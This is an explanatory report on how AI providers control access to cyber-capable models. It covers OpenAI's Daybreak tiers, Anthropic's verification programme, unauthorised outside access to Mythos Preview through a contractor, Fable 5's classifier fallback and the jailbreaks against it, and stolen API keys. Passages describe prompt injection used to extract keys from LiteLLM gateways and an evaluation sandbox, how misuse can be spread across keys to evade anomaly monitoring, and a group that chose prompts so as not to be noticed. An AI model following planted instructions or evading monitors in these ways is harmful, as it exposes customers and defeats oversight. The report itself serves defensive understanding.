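In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that requires passkeys or physical security keys and turns off passwords. It also turns off account recovery by email or text message, because an attacker who controls someone's email could use it to get in. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* notes that Google, Microsoft and others already use the same login standards. From 1 June, OpenAI made the setting compulsory for individuals with access to its most capable and permissive security models. Organisations could instead declare that their own login system resists phishing.

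OpenAI then tightened the rule, and individual Daybreak members now need at least one physical security key whose private key can't leave the device. Many passkeys sync between devices through a password manager or cloud account, which gives an attacker another place to steal them. OpenAI checks a signed statement from the security key about its make and model, so members can't register a software passkey instead. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a deadline of 1 September, after which members without a hardware-backed passkey would return to default access. OpenAI later extended the deadline for existing members to 1 October.

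Under this rule, an honest user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset it. If staff could reset accounts, an attacker could trick them into doing so.

Passkeys do not prevent all credential theft. Malware on the user's computer can still copy a session token after a proper login, though OpenAI reduces this risk by shortening sessions and alerting users to new logins. API keys are another gap, since a program that uses one doesn't use a hardware key. The chief executive of HYPR, which sells passkey login systems, therefore overstated the protection when he said that passkeys "completely neutralize credential theft" (quoted in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, Mitchell, 2026).

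### Use that OpenAI can't see

A provider that refuses less has to rely more on noticing misuse afterwards. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention and other uses it can't observe. It was especially concerned about third-party platforms, where it may know little about the user, the system under test or the purpose of a request.

A Red member's requests to map a network, get past a login and copy a database could all belong to one authorised test. That explanation looks much less plausible if the requests target five unrelated hospitals in one week, but OpenAI can notice this only by comparing requests.

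OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a partial solution called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and answers stay on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and report to OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the text, even when the systems flag it. Organisations must now set this up before using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

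Customers can share records to clear up an alert. A dishonest customer can refuse or share only records that look innocent, and OpenAI then has to decide from the alert alone. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so customers have to arrange it separately.

### Verified people can still misuse access

Verifying a person's identity doesn't establish what they intend to do. An employee of a legitimate security firm may attack a former employer, and an intelligence service can set up a registered company. OpenAI's programme partly addresses this by making misuse riskier. A banned user can't return just by creating a new email address, and investigators have a name to start from. That should deter a penetration tester with a career to lose, but it will do less to deter a government hacker who is safe from arrest.

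OpenAI doesn't rely on identity alone. It also monitors use, restricts members to approved purposes and asks them to make legal declarations.

Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that limits inside the model were never the main means of control. Goller wants customers to monitor what an AI agent does on their networks and limit what it can reach. This is good advice for an honest customer whose agent may do something unintended, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a customer who deliberately uses the agent to attack them.

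Members can also share their access. Hardware keys make it harder to steal access unnoticed, but a member can still lend a key to a friend or type in somebody else's requests. OpenAI forbids resale and sharing with outsiders, and would have to detect violations from changes in how the account is used. Small-scale sharing between two people who do similar work would be very hard to spot.

### Defenders who still meet refusals

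Stricter safeguards block more defenders as well as more attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. Security researchers had also complained to OpenAI about GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them, which refused over two-fifths of the advanced requests in an internal test. Goller said Blue fixed a gap that had left staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unable to use the leading models while responding to a break-in.

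GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% suggests that OpenAI has addressed much of the researchers' complaint, at least for organisations with Red. OpenAI still expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It asks approved users to report clearly defensive requests that it has blocked, but these reports help more with future requests than with an attack already under way.

Some people also lose access through errors in verification. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one member reported losing Blue to a technical fault after more than a month, then being found ineligible when they verified again. OpenAI has since admitted that it removed some individuals' access by mistake, and apologised. It told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision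 or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also makes it hard for honest applicants to know why they were refused.

### Anthropic's verified users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with three tiers, in more detail than OpenAI gives for Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks and covers up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers up to 25 users who test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for this last tier.

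Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence, which for a testing firm can be a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for a year and has public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though demand has delayed Red Team decisions.

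All three tiers include Anthropic's newest Mythos models, with safeguards adjusted to the tier. These models succeed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. An approved individual can therefore do defensive work on Anthropic's strongest models with fewer blocks, while OpenAI's Blue tier doesn't reduce blocks on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also requires data retention unless a customer is exempt. It has turned off API keys in the upper two tiers and will do so in the Defense tier on 15 December 2026. Programs will have to log in without relying on a long-lived secret, which closes a gap that hardware keys leave open.

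### Who counts as a defender

These programmes give private AI companies some power over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access may find flaws that its competitors can't. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone, so they have a commercial interest in it as well as a safety one.

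OpenAI said in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria and more automated decisions. An identity check fits that description fairly well, but an assessment of how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity doesn't. OpenAI also excludes some regions, and it still sets the criteria even when the decisions are automated.

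Anthropic is more open about using its judgement. It may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment where the organisation operates, or because a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules have good security reasons behind them, but they could exclude a legitimate defender because of where it works or whom it serves.

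Governments have started to make some of these decisions too. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly after Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking for a reversal. They feared companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs. Later that month, the administration allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations it had approved. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

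Smaller firms may have trouble getting access regardless of who decides which users qualify. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that high costs and shifting access rules kept small and medium-sized businesses from consistently using the strongest American models. The experts it interviewed said that companies could defend themselves without those models.

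Providers also let smaller firms benefit from these models through companies they already pay for security. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which companies such as IBM and Cloudflare use Daybreak models on behalf of clients, who don't get access themselves. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Mythos 5. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. A client who receives only a finished repair can't ask for an exploit instead. This arrangement should help a small hospital that needs its software fixed, but an independent researcher who wants to explore a new kind of flaw will still need direct access.

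## Claude Mythos Preview: a model for selected organisations, reached by outsiders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to organisations it had chosen. It later let security teams apply for its Mythos models. Offering a model only to chosen organisations is about the strictest access control a provider can use without keeping the model entirely to itself, yet a group of outsiders reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement.

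### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, but its skill at writing and reasoning about code also makes it very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of these flaws and wrote many exploits for them.

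Tom's Hardware noted that some older models can find many of the same bugs, but not as quickly. Speed matters because an attacker who finds flaws faster than developers can fix them has more ways to break in.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. It expected other companies to have similar models before long, and in June it estimated this would take 6 to 12 months. It also said it needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer such a model to everyone.

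### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic asked them to share what they learned where they could. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could reach the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud platforms, so the list of approved organisations had to be enforced on all four.

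On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Before getting access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

Limiting access to selected organisations also depends on choosing the right ones. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, had access through Glasswing, and the US government reportedly suspected that a China-linked entity had obtained the model. The forecasting company FutureSearch put the probability that such an entity had obtained it at roughly 20%. It considered SK Telecom's access nearly certain but thought it highly questionable to call the company China-linked.

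Anthropic discussed the model's abilities with US officials, but it seems to have chosen the partners itself in April. Government agencies got access at different times. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported that outsiders had the model before CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that by June the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) described an official's account of the model being used to test the government's own defenses.

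The government gained more say over the list in June, when Anthropic needed its approval to restore Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

### Two weeks of unauthorised use

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The account came from one anonymous person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is good evidence that somebody in the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how they got in.

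The forum was a Discord channel where members looked for information about unreleased AI models. Most of the details come from Slashdot, which quoted Bloomberg's report at length. The group used bots to search unsecured websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, for information left there by Anthropic and others. The person who spoke to Bloomberg also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluated the models.

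To find Mythos Preview, the group guessed its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train AI, had revealed details of that format. The guess was right, and the group used the contractor's access to reach the model.

According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models without causing damage. It avoided security-related prompts and built things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the launch.

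Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or activity beyond that vendor. It didn't confirm that the group gained access on launch day, guessed the model's location or used it harmlessly. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which would suggest that the fault in the contractor's permissions went beyond one new model.

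Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear how many people used the model and whether anyone with worse intentions than the hobbyists found the same route. A criminal group also tried to obtain a pre-release Claude model, but failed.

### Which control failed

If Bloomberg's source is right, the main failure was probably in authorisation. The contractor's worker had a valid login and permission to evaluate some models, but had to guess where this one was, which suggests that nobody had assigned them to it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* includes an outside view that changing the model's name in a request was enough to reach it. Anthropic could have stopped this at the first request by refusing any account not on a list of those approved for Mythos Preview. OpenAI has this kind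 of check for its specialist security model.

Alternatively, the contractor may have had permission to test Mythos Preview, and the worker may have lacked only the address. In that case, the check correctly let the worker in, and the failure was that other people used the same access.

Stopping those people would have required stronger authentication. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* mentions shared vendor accounts and API keys, which do not appear in Slashdot's long quotation. If several people shared a credential, Anthropic had no easy way to tell them apart. It could have made each worker use a hardware key and accepted requests only from the contractor's registered internet addresses. That would have stopped a worker's friend from using a copied API key at home, but it would not have prevented every kind of deliberate sharing.

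The address was easy to guess because it followed a pattern. A long random name would have prevented this, but Anthropic would have had to share it with about 50 organisations and three cloud companies, and the group's bots were already searching for leaks. A hidden address can delay outsiders, but the system still has to check the identity of anyone who finds it.

Monitoring could have ended the access sooner. Classifiers that look for hacking would have found little in requests for simple websites, but Anthropic could have compared the accounts using Mythos Preview with those approved to use it. This check does not require reading prompts and would have exposed an unapproved account on the first day. If the contractor was approved, detection would have been harder, because Anthropic would have needed to notice that an evaluation account was building websites or connecting from unfamiliar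 places. It might also have needed the contractor's own logs to identify the person responsible.

### Why contractors are a weak point

Developers hire outside firms to test models before release, so these firms' staff need access when hardly anyone else has it. The developer may not control the computers the staff use, and it can't easily see whether they share a login. The Next Web covered criticism of Anthropic for relying on vendors' environments to contain the model when technical controls were needed.

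Contractors also connect developers to companies the developers have never dealt with. Tom's Hardware traced part of the Mythos episode to a weakness in an open-source tool that let hackers into Mercor and exposed its data. The data revealed how Anthropic named its models, and a worker at a different contractor could use that information. Anthropic couldn't have secured every company in this chain, but it controlled the final check on whether the worker's account could use Mythos Preview.

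In *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), IANS's security experts advise customers to scrutinise AI vendors more closely. A bank that sends confidential code to Anthropic, for example, has good reason to ask which outside firms can access the systems that process it.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

In its June announcement about Glasswing, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to all its customers and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic doesn't explain how its assessment changed so quickly, though it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch.

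Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead, and the user is told. If the insurance firm asks Fable 5 to speed up its claims program and then to search the program for security holes, Fable 5 handles the first request, but Opus 4.8 probably handles the second.

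An answer from Opus 4.8 is more useful to an honest customer than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 can still do a lot of the work. An attacker who triggers the classifier gets only what they could have got by asking Opus 4.8 directly. This limits the added risk of releasing the stronger model, as long as the classifier detects the request.

Anthropic tested this by inviting outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give many kinds of help it is meant to refuse. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks no safeguard can completely prevent such jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

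Anthropic said the fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A novelist may never see it, but at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could pay for Fable 5 and rarely get its help with biology. *Behold Mythos!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even with the fallback switched on, Fable 5 scored four points above Opus 4.8 on a broad index of AI ability.

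Users also need to know when the weaker model is answering. Anthropic separately limited requests about developing advanced AI, and at first it didn't show users when these limits applied. A developer could have mistaken a deliberately restricted answer for the model's best work. After complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

### The safety margin and the June shutdown

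Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls these extra blocks a safety margin. A small trick might get a request past the classifier, but with a wide margin the attacker is likely to gain only help that wasn't dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that every jailbreak reported by the end of June was minor in this way.

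One of them nevertheless led to the June restrictions. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. This supports the company's view that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, but the classifier had still missed something Anthropic meant to block.

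The government's order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a widely used model. Anthropic complied, but it couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the relaxation of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

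Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers uninvolved in the dispute got less help from the model.

### What the two approaches cost

A closed list works only if the provider chooses trustworthy members, checks every account, and keeps contractors within their permissions. A general release with safeguards depends on classifiers recognising dangerous requests from anyone, including people who can spend weeks trying to evade them. Someone who gets around a closed list may immediately get the model's full abilities. A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 gives access to much less, though a universal one could give a great many people the help that Glasswing reserved for its members.

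The closed list is much more restrictive for people outside it. By June, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The list also excluded people who wanted the model for other work, such as analysing contracts. Fable 5 gave those people most of what they wanted. Security teams gained less, because the classifiers are most likely to interrupt the work they need a stronger model for.

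Anthropic now combines the two approaches. Everyone can use Fable 5.2 with safeguards, and verified organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. The original Glasswing members have moved into the most restricted of the three verification tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. It gives only the Mythos score for cybersecurity, so a security team can't tell from these results how much performance it would lose by using Fable.

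## Stolen keys and resold accounts

A provider can check a customer carefully and still serve someone who has stolen the customer's API key. The account is genuine and its owner pays the bill, so at first nothing looks wrong.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes several groups that used or sold other people's access to Claude. The keys and logins came from customers, or from companies that held customers' keys. Anthropic found no break-in to its own systems by the groups that stole keys during their attacks.

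### What a thief gains

Anthropic says that stolen keys give thieves loot, compute and cover. Brokers buy stolen keys and session tokens and supply them to unauthorised resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out and then switch to another. Some resellers also serve companies that want to copy a model. A thief who keeps the key can run AI agents against many targets while the key's owner pays for the computing. This activity appears in the provider's records as the owner's, so a banned hacker can return without opening a new account.

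Programmers often leave keys in code on GitHub, in mobile apps, on websites and in containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run), so many thieves don't have to break into anything. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for secrets. Software tested the secrets it found and sent the working ones, sorted into over 100 types, to a group on the messaging app Telegram.

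AI agents now do some of this searching. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used agents to search GitHub for the secrets that business applications use to log in, and then to exploit those applications. These secrets weren't AI keys, but agents could find an AI key in the same code just as easily.

Other thieves look for places that hold many keys. A company that uses several models may send its requests through a gateway, a program that stores the keys for all of them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency on exposed AI systems, including gateways that run the software LiteLLM. Anthropic also saw attackers extract keys from LiteLLM set-ups by prompt injection, planting instructions in text that a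 model will read.

### Attacks on other people's keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. Anthropic tracks this person as GTG-50029, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who abuse AI. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public containers for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. A proxy, a program that relays requests, then rotated the hacktivist's requests among the valid keys, which mixed them with requests from the keys' owners.

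The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Anthropic disrupted the campaign but doesn't explain how it detected it, so it is hard to judge how well its monitoring handles this kind of mixing.

Several extortion groups came across victims' AI keys while stealing other things, and switched to using those keys for their attack work. Anthropic suspects the groups are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Neither the key's owner nor Anthropic seems to have noticed quickly, or somebody would presumably have cancelled it.

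Some of these keys came from the victims' software suppliers, so a company could have guarded its own network well and still lost its key. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the affiliates and worked with victims and authorities to deal with the damage.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked hotel booking and finance platforms before it turned to the AI industry. It planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running automated tests. The sandbox held the vendor's working keys for several AI providers, and the instructions caused the sandbox to expose those keys to the group. The group then switched from its own keys to the stolen ones to continue attacking the vendor, so the vendor paid for part of the attack.

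The group used the same machines to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, making slight changes each time to the method that had worked. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but every route it tried failed. The vendor might have lost much less if the keys in its sandbox had had low spending limits and worked only from its own network. Because the stolen keys belonged to accounts with several providers, each provider could see only part of the misuse.

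### A reseller that stole from its customers

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave customers also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers.

Anthropic was unlikely to notice the fake service from its own traffic, because the customers' requests never reached Claude. The first sign in its records would probably have been a stranger using one of the stolen logins.

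Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which websites posed as discount sellers and persuaded visitors to install imitations of tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The imitations collected every login on the computer and kept running. If Anthropic or the victim cancelled a stolen session, the software captured the next login and sent it to the thieves. Resetting the account doesn't help much until somebody removes the software.

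### Microsoft takes a reseller network to court

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities with Azure's image generator. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's account from May 2025. Revoking keys one by one wouldn't stop people who could easily get more, so the company also went after the network supplying the keys, which it calls Storm-2139.

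In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada announced the case for Microsoft and said the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites. But Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says the company doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all the keys. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

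According to the complaint, the defendants built an app for making images and a proxy that passed each request to Azure with a stolen key. People using the app didn't need to find a key or write code. Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access, and users who made the images. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one proxy had over 3,500 users, but the sender may have wanted to make a rival look worse.

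Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, at first against ten people it couldn't name, under laws against computer fraud and racketeering, among others. A provider can revoke a key by itself, but it needs a court's help to take over somebody else's website. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that Microsoft could also redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, gather evidence through the court sooner than usual, and have evidence preserved where the group had hosted its tools.

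In response to the seizure, some of the network's members published the lawyers' personal details, and others sent the lawyers tips that blamed one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that they developed or supplied the tools. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, though it can bring them again.

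Microsoft was by then preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad, but there is no public sign of a conviction or a final judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue. It reports arrests in Nigeria after one of Microsoft's other cases and prison sentences in Egypt after another, but neither for Storm-2139. The lawsuit disrupted the service and revealed the identities of some of its alleged operators. However, it began five months after Microsoft found the first stolen key, so a provider can't rely on the courts to stop a theft in progress.

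### Why mixed traffic is hard to detect

The first Storm-2139 key drew attention because someone was using it to make forbidden images. According to Microsoft's complaint, three of the unnamed defendants got into the company's systems but don't appear to have made anything that broke its rules, so a content classifier would not have flagged them.

The provider can instead use anomaly scoring to look for changes in how the account is used, but extra activity is much harder to spot on a busy account than on a quiet one.

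Suppose the insurance firm's program makes 10,000 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily number varies) of 800. A thief adds 500 requests a day. The new average of 10,500 is well within the normal range, so no single day looks suspicious. Over 30 days the ups and downs partly cancel out. If they are independent from day to day, the standard deviation of the monthly average is only

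800 / √30 ≈ 146

The extra 500 requests are now about 3.4 standard deviations above normal, which should stand out. But by then the thief has had a month of use, and the firm might have gained a few customers and grown by 5% anyway.

Suppose the thief has ten such keys and spreads the same 500 requests among them. Each owner's traffic rises by 50 requests a day, which is about a third of a standard deviation even when traffic is averaged over a month. Nobody could reliably detect that from volume alone. The hacktivist's proxy rotated keys in this way, though Anthropic doesn't give the number of keys or requests.

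A change of location can be a better clue. If the firm's program always runs on the same two servers, a request from anywhere else is suspicious. But many customers run programs on cloud machines whose internet addresses change, or give a key to employees who travel. A change in the type of work can also be a clue. If a key used for summarising claims is suddenly used to write network scanners, it has probably been stolen, but the same request from a software company might come from one of its own engineers.

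Graeber explains in *Artificial authentication* that Azure's logs record an identity when a program uses a token from Microsoft's identity system, but not when it uses an API key. With a token, an investigator can trace each request to a particular person or program. Azure keys also keep working until somebody regenerates them, so a thief can choose when to use them.

The provider sees all its customers' traffic, so it can spot connections that no single customer could, such as requests from one internet address carrying the keys of ten unrelated companies. This is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove theft, since unrelated customers may share a gateway or a cloud company's addresses. A thief can make the link harder to find by using a different address for each key.

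### Countermeasures and who applies them

Most of the countermeasures need work from both sides.

| Measure | The customer's part | The provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for exposed keys | Check code, apps and containers before publishing them | Act on reports of exposed keys |
| Short-lived or restricted keys | Adapt programs to use them, and list the networks allowed to connect | Offer them, preferably as the default |
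| Spending limits | Choose a limit close to normal use | Enforce the limit |
| Alerts on changed location or workload | Explain what is normal and answer alerts promptly | Compare activity over time and across accounts |
| Fast revocation | Report the theft, find the leak and replace the key | Cancel the key and warn its owner |

Scanning code for exposed keys can stop a theft before it causes any loss. GitHub (2024) announced that it would search public code for Anthropic keys and forward any it found to Anthropic. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* explains that the company automatically deactivates these keys and emails their owners, without waiting for evidence of misuse. Customers who pay for GitHub's advanced security service can also scan their private code.

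This arrangement covers only code on GitHub. The hacktivist searched public containers, and the French-speaking criminal searched Android apps, so customers have to check these themselves. A mobile app is safer without the key in it. The app can instead send its request to the company's own server, which adds the key and passes the request to the provider.

The extortion groups used the stolen key for three weeks. If it had been a token that expired after an hour, they would have had to keep stealing new ones. Hourly expiry would have stopped someone who copied a credential once, but not an intruder who could return to the same machine. Microsoft advises customers to use its identity system for programs in production, yet API keys remain the default on most Azure services. Customers in a hurry tend to accept the default, so Microsoft could probably prevent more thefts by changing it than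 by repeating the advice.

Customers can also restrict where a key works. An Azure customer can list the networks that may reach its models, and requests from any other network fail even with a valid key. This should stop a thief who copies a key from a public container and uses it at home, but it won't stop an intruder already inside the customer's network. Passkeys don't help in either case because they protect only people's logins.

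How well a spending limit protects a customer depends on the amount the customer chooses. If the firm normally spends $400 a month and sets a limit of $600, a thief can cost it about $200. A limit of $200,000, the cap in Anthropic's highest standard tier, would hardly protect it. But a tight limit can shut down the firm's own program in a busy month. It also may not prevent much harm to others, since a skilled attacker could do a lot of damage with $200 of computing.

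Graeber suggests an alert that customers can run themselves. The customer keeps the key in a digital vault that records each retrieval, then looks for requests to the model with no retrieval within two minutes. A thief with a copied key has no reason to open the vault, so the thief's requests should trigger the alert. This works best for a program that runs occasionally and fetches the key each time. A busy program that fetches the key every minute would hide the thief's requests, because there would always be a recent retrieval. A program that fetches the key once a day and keeps it in memory would set off constant false alarms.

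Providers can revoke a stolen key within seconds, but some of the criminals in Anthropic's report created new keys inside their victims' accounts to keep access after the original stopped working. An owner therefore has to delete any keys it doesn't recognise and find out how the first one leaked. Revocation also stops the owner's own programs until they have a new key. Firms that have practised replacing their keys can act at once, but a firm may hesitate for days if it has pasted the same key into a dozen programs.

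### How responsibility divides

Contracts put much of the responsibility on the customer. Under the agreement Microsoft quotes in its complaint, the customer controls its end users' access and is responsible for any use that breaks the terms. A later version of Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number, because anyone who has it can run up charges for its owner. Many countries limit how much cardholders can lose to fraud, but the owner of an API key may have no such protection.

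Microsoft treated the owners of the keys that Storm-2139 used as victims and helped them improve their security. It also told the court that the defendants had fraudulently obtained services worth more than $5,000 from Microsoft itself, which suggests that the company bore some of the cost. Microsoft doesn't mention refunds in its account of the case.

It seems fair to hold customers responsible when they publish a key in their own code, because they can most easily prevent it. The case is weaker when a supplier loses the key, or when the customer used a permanent key because the provider made that the default. Providers are also better placed than customers to catch a thief who rotates among many accounts, because each customer sees only a small share of the misuse.

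These agreements also leave out the people the thief goes on to attack. The French retail chain may never have dealt with Anthropic or the company whose key the extortion groups were using, and it had no say in how either protected that key.

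## Espionage through Claude: from first suspicion to banned accounts

Spies also misuse AI models, and a government can give them the time and money to hide it well. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Because Anthropic published some of the dates, the case shows more clearly than most how a provider goes from first suspecting misuse to banning accounts.

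Anthropic's threat intelligence team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, and identifies who is behind it if the evidence allows. The team then bans accounts to disrupt the activity and uses the findings to strengthen safeguards.

### Detection

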